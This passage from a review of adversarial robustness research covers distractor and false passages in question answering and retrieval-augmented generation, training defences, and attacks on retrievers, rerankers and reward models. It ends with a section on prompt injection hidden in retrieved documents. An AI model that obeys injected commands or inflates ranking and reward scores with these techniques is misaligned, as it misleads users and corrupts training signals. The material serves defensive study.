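2. **Answer.** A version of RoBERTa estimates how likely each span is to be the answer to some question. If $s_i$ is a vector for a possible first word, $e_j$ a vector for a possible last word and $d$ their length, the probability is

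$$p(a_{ij}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{s_i \cdot e_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The program keeps spans with a probability above 0.5.

3. **Question.** BART, a network that generates text, writes a question for each span. It has learned from the adversarial questions and 10,000 from SQuAD.
4. **Check.** Six question-answering models, trained from different random starting points, answer the question. If at least five give the intended answer, the program keeps it. Otherwise, if at least two agree on another answer, that answer becomes the label. If no two agree, the program discards the question.

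According to one passage, the actor Derek Jacobi "provided the character's re-introduction" in a 2007 episode of *Doctor Who*. From this passage, BART generated the question "Who portrayed the Master in the 2007 episode 'Utopia'?" when trained only on SQuAD, and "Who re-introduced the character of the Master?" when trained on both sources.

The researchers checked 30 generated questions by hand and judged 93.3% valid when BART was trained on both sources, compared with 76.7% when it was trained only on adversarial questions. The complicated questions BART generated often did not match the intended answer.

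Relabelling helped because a disagreement can mean either that the question is bad or that it is hard. RoBERTa scored 40.3 F1 on questions people had written to fool it when it was trained only on questions that all six models answered as intended. With relabelling, it scored 44.6, and removing unlikely answer spans as well raised this to 45.9. It still did better with human-written data, scoring 54.2 after training on SQuAD and the human-written adversarial questions.

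The program generates questions in the style of those that fooled earlier models. The procedure never tests whether the new questions fool a model, and the program keeps many that all six models can already answer.

### New attempts by people

The researchers next trained RoBERTa on 314,811 synthetic questions, then on SQuAD and the human adversarial questions. They asked new crowdworkers to fool this model and three others, assigning each worker to one model without saying which. Workers earned a bonus for every success that an expert confirmed, and could write at most 50 questions.

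The main measure averages the success rates of individual workers, so that a few prolific ones don't dominate. If one worker succeeds with 2 of 50 questions and another with 1 of 5, their rates are 4% and 20%, and the average is 12%. Pooling their questions would give 3 of 55, or about 5%. The table compares this average with F1 on the existing test questions against RoBERTa:

| Training data | F1 on existing questions | Workers' average success rate |
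|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 26.4 | 20.7% |
| SQuAD and human adversarial questions | 53.1 | 17.6% |
| With 314,811 synthetic questions added | 58.0 | 8.8% |
| With a further 1.5 million synthetic questions | 57.8 | 12.3% |

Training on human adversarial questions doubled the model's score on the existing test questions but barely reduced how often workers could write new questions that fooled it. Pooling the questions reduced this rate somewhat more, from 21.4% to 15.5%. Training on synthetic questions added only 4.9 points to the test score but halved the workers' success rate. The score on a fixed test set was therefore a poor guide to how well a model resisted people who could see its answers and adapt.

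Only 30 to 40 people tested each model, so small differences between models may reflect who was assigned to each. This could explain why the model trained on the most synthetic questions was easier to fool than the one trained on fewer.

One question that fooled the model trained on human adversarial data was "What was the correct length of the Rhine in kilometers?" The passage said that the accepted length was 1,230 kilometres until 1932, and that 1,232 was confirmed after researchers discovered an error. The model answered 1,230. Other successful questions were more debatable. One worker asked the model trained on synthetic data which Harvard faculty member worked in a field closely related to Lisa Randall's. The passage described Randall and Roy Glauber as physicists and Alyssa Goodman as an astrophysicist. The model answered Glauber, but the expected answer was Goodman.

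People can also repeat the process, writing new examples to fool each newly trained model. Kaushik and colleagues cite studies of natural language inference and offensive-language detection in which several rounds of this improved performance on adversarial examples or made models harder to fool.

### Changes that the writers did not make

The 2021 paper also gives some evidence about other kinds of attack. It used CheckList, a collection of simple tests that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020. Some tests make an edit that shouldn't affect the answer, and others check a particular reading skill. These are the failure rates, in percent, for three of the four RoBERTa models:

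| Test | SQuAD | With human adversarial questions | With synthetic questions too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a random sentence to the passage | 14.9 | 14.5 | 6.3 |
| Swap neighbouring letters in the question | 12.5 | 12.8 | 7.0 |
| Change a person's name throughout | 9.1 | 10.2 | 4.8 |
| Understand "not" in a question | 85.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Tell a profession from a nationality | 68.8 | 37.5 | 23.7 |

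Training on questions people wrote to fool the model taught it some reading skills, including how to handle "not" in a question, which it had almost always got wrong. This supports the case for using varied questions written by people, since nobody had written a rule to generate questions about negation. But the same training gave no protection against typing errors or an unrelated sentence added to the passage. The workers had written new questions about unaltered passages, so the training data had no examples of either kind of edit.

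The random-sentence test is the most similar of these tests to AddSent, but it is easier because nobody designed the sentence to look like an answer.

Adding synthetic questions roughly halved the failure rate on all three edits, although the program had not made such edits either. It's unclear whether the questions' adversarial style caused the improvement, because *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* does not report results on these tests for a model trained with the same number of synthetic questions in SQuAD's ordinary style.

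A smaller comparison, with about 87,600 synthetic training questions of each kind and no human-written ones, does show an effect of style. On questions people wrote to fool BERT, RoBERTa scored 32.3 F1 when the question generator had learned only from SQuAD, and 44.1 when the generator had also learned from adversarial questions. On SQuAD, the score rose only from 82.6 to 84.7.

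## Language models that answer from retrieved documents, 2023 to 2026

A SQuAD model receives a single passage that someone has already matched to the question. Many newer systems have to find the passages themselves. A search component called the retriever picks the documents that seem most relevant from a large collection, and a second model, the reranker, may then sort them. A language model receives the question with the top passages and writes an answer in its own words. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

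In this setup, misleading text can reach the model without an attacker, because retrievers make mistakes. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) describe a question about who plays Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital*. Llama-2-13B, an open language model from Meta, answered correctly from memory, but it got the answer wrong when the retriever supplied a passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing a character called Cooper. Although nobody wrote the passage to fool a model, it works like an AddSent distractor because it shares a name and a topic with the question but is about a different role.

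### Which passages count as distractors

Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*, divide unhelpful passages into related, irrelevant and false ones. A passage can also contain an instruction to the model. The table applies these categories to the invented question "Who paid for the repair of Orsby mill?", whose correct answer is Peter Holt:

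| Kind of passage | Example | Distractor in the 2017 sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Related | "Anna Reed paid for the repair of Velm mill." | Yes |
| Irrelevant | "In 1920 the poet left for Quill." | No, it does not resemble an answer |
| False | "Anna Reed paid for the repair of Orsby mill." | No, it contradicts the correct answer |
| With an instruction | A line telling the model which name to give | No, it is a command, not a misleading fact |

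A careful reader can still find the correct answer in an AddSent example, but a false passage can make this impossible. If the text says that Peter Holt paid for the mill and then that Anna Reed did, a reader can't tell from the text alone who paid. A model that answers such a question wrongly has not necessarily misread the text. It may also reach the right answer because it learned it in training or detected something odd about how the researchers made the false passage.

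Irrelevant passages seem to cause some errors without offering the model a fake answer. Yoran and colleagues inspected questions from Natural Questions that Llama-2-13B had answered correctly until it received an unhelpful passage. The model's wrong answer appeared in the passage 77% of the time when the passage came from low in the search results, but only 37% of the time when it came from a search for a different question. Learning to reject fake answers may therefore not help much against random passages.

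### Training on passages of mixed quality

Yoran and colleagues wanted a model that benefits from relevant passages and loses nothing from irrelevant ones. They fine-tuned Llama-2-13B separately on three datasets, using at most 1,000 questions from each. Natural Questions was one of them, and the other two contain questions that require several steps. For each step, the program picked one of three passages with equal probability:

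- the top search result;
- a result from much lower in the list, usually around tenth;
- the top result for a different question.

The training label was the correct answer whichever passage the model received. Two comparison models trained on the same questions, one without any passages and the other with only the top results. These are the scores averaged over the three datasets, by calculation from the published figures:

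| Passage in the test | Trained without passages | Trained on top results | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7 | | |
| Top result | 58.2 | 60.7 | 60.9 |
| Low-ranked result | 48.1 | 50.1 | 50.5 |
| Random | 46.0 | 45.3 | 48.4 |

Random passages lowered the score of the model trained without passages by 2.7 points, and training on the mixture recovered almost all of that loss. The model trained only on top results tests whether the protection transfers to other kinds of passages. It did almost as well as the model trained on the mixture when given low-ranked results, but scored 3.2 points below it when given random passages. The top search result is sometimes unhelpful too, so its training probably included passages much like the low-ranked ones. It included few passages on a completely different subject.

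Yoran and colleagues also trained on the two multi-step datasets together and tested the models on two others. On Bamboogle, a set of 120 multi-step questions, the model trained on the mixture scored 43.6 with random passages, compared with 29.8 for the model trained without passages. On Fermi, which asks for rough estimates of quantities, the scores were 27.6 and 25.3, but the model trained only on top results did equally well there. The benefit can thus carry over to new kinds of question, though these tests used the same kinds of passage as training.

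Even a few examples can teach a model to rely too much on its passages. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-2-13B answered questions from Natural Questions with six worked examples in its prompt. It scored 29.6 without a passage. With a random passage, it scored 28.2 if the worked examples contained no passages, but 17.2 if each example included its top search result. Those search results were nearly always useful, as the passages in SQuAD 1.1 are.

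Another defence needs no retraining. A small separate model checks whether the passage supports the answer, and if it doesn't, the system uses the language model's answer without a passage. On Natural Questions with random passages, this raised the score of one version from 22.0 to 29.4, almost the score without passages. But the check also discarded helpful passages, and with top results the score fell from 40.6 to 37.0. It would probably not catch false passages, since a false passage stating that Anna Reed paid for Orsby mill still supports the answer "Anna Reed".

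### Training on the hardest passage

The mixture in that experiment was fixed in advance, whereas Fang and colleagues let the model's errors determine which passages it learned from. They prepared four versions of each training question. One included only a passage with the correct answer, and the other three added an irrelevant passage, a related one and a false one, respectively.

At each training step, the program calculates the model's loss on all four versions and trains mainly on the one with the largest loss. This is the min-max objective with only four options to search, so finding the worst case takes four calculations instead of thousands of queries. A second term penalises a large difference between the hardest and easiest versions:

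$$L_{\text{adaptive}} = L_{\max} + 0.1\,(L_{\max} - L_{\min})^2$$

Suppose the losses are 0.2 with the correct passage alone, 0.3 with the irrelevant passage, 0.5 with the related one and 0.9 with the false one. The program uses the version with the false passage, and the total is $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.7^2 \approx 0.95$. The model also learns to classify which kind of passage it received.

Fang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 4,500 questions and tested it on 3,000 others, all from three existing datasets. For comparison, they trained the same model in several other ways, including a version of Yoran and colleagues' mixture. These are the F1 scores:

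| Training | Correct passage alone | With irrelevant passage | With related passage | With false passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 56.1 | 53.1 | 51.8 |
| Correct passage only | 80.3 | 79.3 | 73.3 | 73.1 |
| Top two search results | 80.0 | 81.1 | 76.0 | 73.1 |
| Yoran and colleagues' mixture | 80.1 | 79.3 | 74.8 | 75.5 |
| All four versions of each question | 85.5 | 85.3 | 83.1 | 83.3 |
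| Adaptive method | 87.2 | 86.8 | 85.1 | 86.3 |

Neither the top two search results nor the mixture used for training included the deliberately false passages, so results on those passages measure how well the protection transfers. The model trained only on correct passages lost 7.2 points to false passages. Training on the mixture recovered 33% of that loss. Training on the top two search results recovered none of it, although it recovered 39% of the loss from related passages. Learning to dismiss passages about something else does not seem to help much against false passages on the right subject.

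Adaptive training almost closed the gap, but it included all three kinds of unhelpful passage used in the test. The share of the loss it recovered would exceed 100%, because the model's score with the correct passage alone also rose by nearly 7 points. The loss that remained after training is a fairer comparison. False passages still lowered the score by 0.9 points for the adaptively trained model and by 2.2 points for the model trained on all four versions. Training on every kind of passage therefore accounts for most of the improvement, and choosing the hardest one at each step adds a little more.

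Fang and colleagues made each false passage by replacing only the answer in a true one, so a passage might describe one person's life under another person's name. The model may have learned to detect answers that don't fit the rest of the passage, much as the 2017 model may have learned to detect "Jeff Dean". False passages written from scratch would help test this, and are closer to what someone spreading false information would write.

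Always training on the worst case left the model less protected against irrelevant passages, the easiest kind. The program mostly selected related and false passages, which did the most damage. When Fang and colleagues removed the term that balances the losses, F1 with false passages rose slightly, from 86.3 to 87.0, but F1 with irrelevant passages fell from 86.8 to 83.9.

Among models without adversarial training, larger ones were less affected by distractors. When a related passage was added, Llama-2-7B's score fell by 12.5 points, the 70-billion-parameter version's by 5.5, and GPT-3.5's by 3.3. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores don't show how the much stronger models of 2026 handle distractors.

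### More misleading passages, and random ones

In 2025, two groups took opposite approaches to choosing passages for training. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, looked for the most misleading passages they could find. To measure how misleading a passage is, they ask a model to answer a question from that passage alone, or to decline if the passage doesn't contain the answer. For a question $q$ and an unhelpful passage $p$, the distracting effect is the probability that the model fails to decline:

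$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{decline} \mid q, p)$$

If a model declines to answer with a probability of 0.1, the passage has a distracting effect of 0.9. The scores correlated strongly across models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, so a passage that misleads one model will often mislead another, as AddSent's distractors did.

Better search made the problem worse in one respect, because the wrong passages it returned were more distracting. Among passages that did not contain the answer, those near the top of the search results distracted the language model more than those further down, and reranking increased the effect near the top. A passage that two search models wrongly rank as relevant is apparently more likely to mislead the language model too. Wrong passages taken from an older retriever for training may therefore be easier for the language model to ignore than those a newer retriever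 returns.

Amiraz and colleagues modified the retriever so that it searched for passages close to the question but far from the correct answer. If $E(q)$ and $E(a)$ are the vectors that represent the question and the answer, the modified search uses

$$E(q) - \lambda E(a)$$

where $\lambda$ controls how strongly the search avoids the answer. They also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, write four kinds of passage:

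| Kind | What the passage does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Related topic | Discusses something close to the question | Gives the birth date of Abraham Lincoln's son when the question is about Lincoln |
| Hypothetical | Describes a situation with a different answer | Describes how Roman couples marked a fifth anniversary when the question is about the traditional gift |
| Negation | Mentions a wrong answer and denies it | Calls it a misconception that students pay no tax on earnings |
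| Uncertain statement | Presents a wrong answer as a possibility | Says that builders may have used a sloping bank of earth for the pyramids |

A program removed any passage that contained or implied the correct answer. Most of these examples are distractors in the sense used in 2017, and the last two kinds resemble the denials and hedged claims that Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh added to AddSent. For a considerable share of questions, combining the methods produced a much more misleading passage than any single method did.

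Amiraz and colleagues report that fine-tuning on these passages improved answering accuracy by up to 7.5% over fine-tuning on passages from ordinary search. This supports choosing training passages for their difficulty, but an overall gain does not show whether training on uncertain statements, for example, also protects a model against denials. *Noise-Robust Abstractive Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2025) mentions a benchmark with seven types of unhelpful passage but uses a simpler classification, because training against so many types requires a lot of computation.

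Misrahi, Chirkova and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation*, used the easiest passages to obtain, which were random ones. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, on general questions with five retrieved documents each. In some versions, random documents replaced the least relevant of the five. They then tested the models in three ways:

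- with four of the five documents replaced by random ones, as in training;
- without reranking, so that the documents were less well chosen;
- with 20 documents instead of five.

The table first shows accuracy under normal conditions, as judged by another language model. It then shows the number of correct answers in each test as a share of the number under normal conditions. All figures are for general questions. In the last two rows, the training answers came from a stronger model instead of the original datasets.

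| Training | Normal accuracy | Random documents | No reranking | 20 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary | 65% | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| With random documents | 61% | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Model-written answers | 64% | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Model-written answers and random documents | 60% | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Training with random documents raised the ratio on the matching test from 0.83 to 0.94. The ratios on the other two tests also rose slightly with the original answers, but with model-written answers the ratio for 20 documents fell from 0.95 to 0.91. Misrahi and colleagues conclude that this training helps when the test contains the same kind of noise, but not necessarily with other changes.

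The ratios make the training look better than it was, because normal accuracy fell by 4 points. Multiplying each ratio by normal accuracy gives the approximate accuracy in that test. With random documents, accuracy rose from about 54% to 57%, but with 20 documents it fell from about 62% to 60%, even though the ratio improved.

The untrained model had the highest ratios in the table on two of the three tests. Ordinary fine-tuning improved its accuracy on general questions but made it more sensitive to random documents, perhaps because the documents in the fine-tuning data were usually relevant. Part of the benefit of training on random documents therefore came from undoing the sensitivity that fine-tuning had added.

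### Attacks on the search component

A document can mislead a language model only if the model receives it, so the retriever and reranker are also targets. Both score each passage by how well it matches the search query, and an attacker who raises the score of a useless passage can get it passed to the language model. Reward models, which score a language model's responses during training, have similar weaknesses.

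*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tested whether protection transfers between two families of attack on all three kinds of model. One family changes existing text, for example by swapping letters or replacing words. The other inserts an unrelated sentence or a copy of the search query and leaves the existing text unchanged. AddSent and AddAny belong to the second family, but they target the model that answers.

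In attacks that change text, a program edited an irrelevant passage until it ranked first, or a poor response until it outscored a better one. Most of these attacks succeeded within the limit of 512 edits, so the average number of edits is more informative than the success rate. Inserting an unrelated sentence counted as a successful attack if it raised the score of a good passage or response. Inserting a query counted if it moved an irrelevant passage to first place.

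The training methods included character and word edits, word replacements chosen with the model's gradient, small shifts to word vectors, and inserted content. In this table, higher numbers are better in the two columns of edits, and lower numbers are better in the two columns of success rates:

| Model | Training | Character and word edits needed | Gradient-guided replacements needed | Inserted sentence succeeds | Inserted query succeeds |
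|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Ordinary | 62.7 | 16.2 | 31.2% | 4.31% |
| Retriever | Character and word edits | 161 | 20.3 | 29.5% | 3.48% |
| Retriever | Gradient-guided replacements | 66.4 | 18.4 | 30.2% | 3.74% |
| Retriever | Word-vector shifts | 80.2 | 17.4 | 28.2% | 3.99% |
| Retriever | Inserted content | 63.8 | 16.0 | 10.2% | 1.70% |
| Retriever | Combined | 163 | 24.2 | 10.4% | 1.28% |
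| Reranker | Ordinary | 122 | 61.8 | 21.1% | 3.08% |
| Reranker | Character and word edits | 270 | 106 | 23.0% | 3.05% |
| Reranker | Gradient-guided replacements | 202 | 178 | 21.8% | 2.96% |
| Reranker | Word-vector shifts | 168 | 76.2 | 20.1% | 3.29% |
| Reranker | Inserted content | 112 | 52.4 | 0.20% | 0.03% |
| Reranker | Combined | 273 | 151 | 0.32% | 0.03% |
| Reward model | Ordinary | 97.9 | 93.8 | 2.33% | |
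| Reward model | Character and word edits | 256 | 176 | 1.79% | |
| Reward model | Gradient-guided replacements | 226 | 258 | 2.04% | |
| Reward model | Word-vector shifts | 148 | 123 | 1.99% | |
| Reward model | Inserted content | 163 | 142 | 0.03% | |
| Reward model | Combined | 276 | 272 | 0.03% | |

Training on changes to existing text did little to stop attacks that insert new text. Training on character and word edits more than doubled the number of such edits needed to fool the reranker, but inserted sentences succeeded slightly more often than before. Training on shifts to word vectors lowered the success rate of inserted sentences by 3 points for the retriever and 1 point for the reranker, while training on inserted content lowered it by 21 points for both. The weak effect of word-vector shifts on insertions is consistent with Yang and colleagues' 2019 result on AddSent.

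Training on inserted content also usually gave little protection against character and word edits. Fooling the retriever took about as many edits as before, and fooling the reranker took slightly fewer. Fooling the reward model, however, took 163 edits instead of 98, a larger gain than training on word-vector shifts produced. Reward models may differ in some way that helps protection carry over, but size may also explain the result, since Tamber and colleagues' reward model was the largest of the three networks, with 3 billion parameters compared with 0.6 billion for the reranker. Testing models of equal size would help to separate these explanations.

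Tamber and colleagues repeated the training at several strengths and calculated rank correlations between strength and robustness, where 1 means robustness always rose with strength and −1 means it always fell. Between the strength of training on inserted content and robustness to character and word edits, the correlation was 0.07 for the retriever, −0.20 for the reranker and 0.64 for the reward model. These correlations measure the consistency of a trend but not its size. For example, the success rate of sentence insertions on the retriever fell fairly consistently as word-vector training got stronger, with a correlation of −0.58, but at medium strength it had fallen only from 31.2% to 28.2%.

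Combining the methods protected the models against both families of attacks, as training on several attacks together had done for Maharana and Bansal. The combined training left out one of the test attacks, in which another language model proposed plausible replacement words. The number of edits this attack needed rose from 34 to 44 for the retriever, from 88 to 116 for the reranker and from 49 to 83 for the reward model, but it still succeeded more than 92% of the time. The protection therefore extended to a new way of choosing words within a family of attacks used in training, but it only slowed the attack.

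The combined training did not noticeably harm ordinary performance. On standard search tests, the retriever's average score rose from 57.0 to 57.7 and the reranker's from 61.5 to 62.4, while the reward model's average accuracy fell from 63.3 to 62.9. Tamber and colleagues also used the reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B, a process that rewards responses the reward model overrates. In one comparison, an AI judge preferred the version trained with the more robust reward model 45.8% of the time and the version trained with the ordinary one 38.9% of the time; the rest were ties. This is some evidence of protection against an opponent that adapts, although the judge assessed only response quality.

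A study of spam filters also found that protection depended on the kind of edit. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained BERT on messages with inserted or invisible characters. It came within 2.3 points of a fully trained model on five related edits but fell 19.8 points short on look-alike characters from other alphabets. The training still raised accuracy on look-alike characters from 41.3% to 79.7%. There was little room for improvement on the related edits, where ordinary BERT already scored 94% to 97%.

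### Instructions hidden in documents

A retrieved document can also contain instructions to the model, for example to give a particular answer whatever the question is, which researchers call prompt injection. Distractors exploit a model's failure to check what a sentence is about, whereas injected instructions work because language models learn to follow instructions and receive the user's request and the documents as one continuous text. A model could recognise that every sentence about Velm mill is irrelevant to Orsby mill and still obey a command in the same passage.

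Yoran and colleagues, Fang and colleagues, and Misrahi and colleagues trained models with retrieved passages that contained unhelpful or false statements, not commands. Tamber and colleagues tested insertions of ordinary sentences and search queries. Their training might still help indirectly against inserted instructions, because an instruction can affect the language model only if the retriever selects the document that contains it. A retriever that doesn't score documents higher for unrelated inserted text may be harder to exploit in this way, but this would need to be tested with actual instructions.

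Researchers have more evidence on a related problem, in which the user attacks the model with a prompt meant to make it produce harmful text. Tamber and colleagues describe a 2024 defence that trained language models on attack prompts from one gradient-guided search method, without testing other ways of choosing the words. They also cite work in which training on word-vector shifts often made language models more resistant to several families of attack, though it made them somewhat less useful. These defences address requests that the model should refuse. With a hidden instruction, the user's question is usually harmless, and the model has to answer it while ignoring someone else's command.
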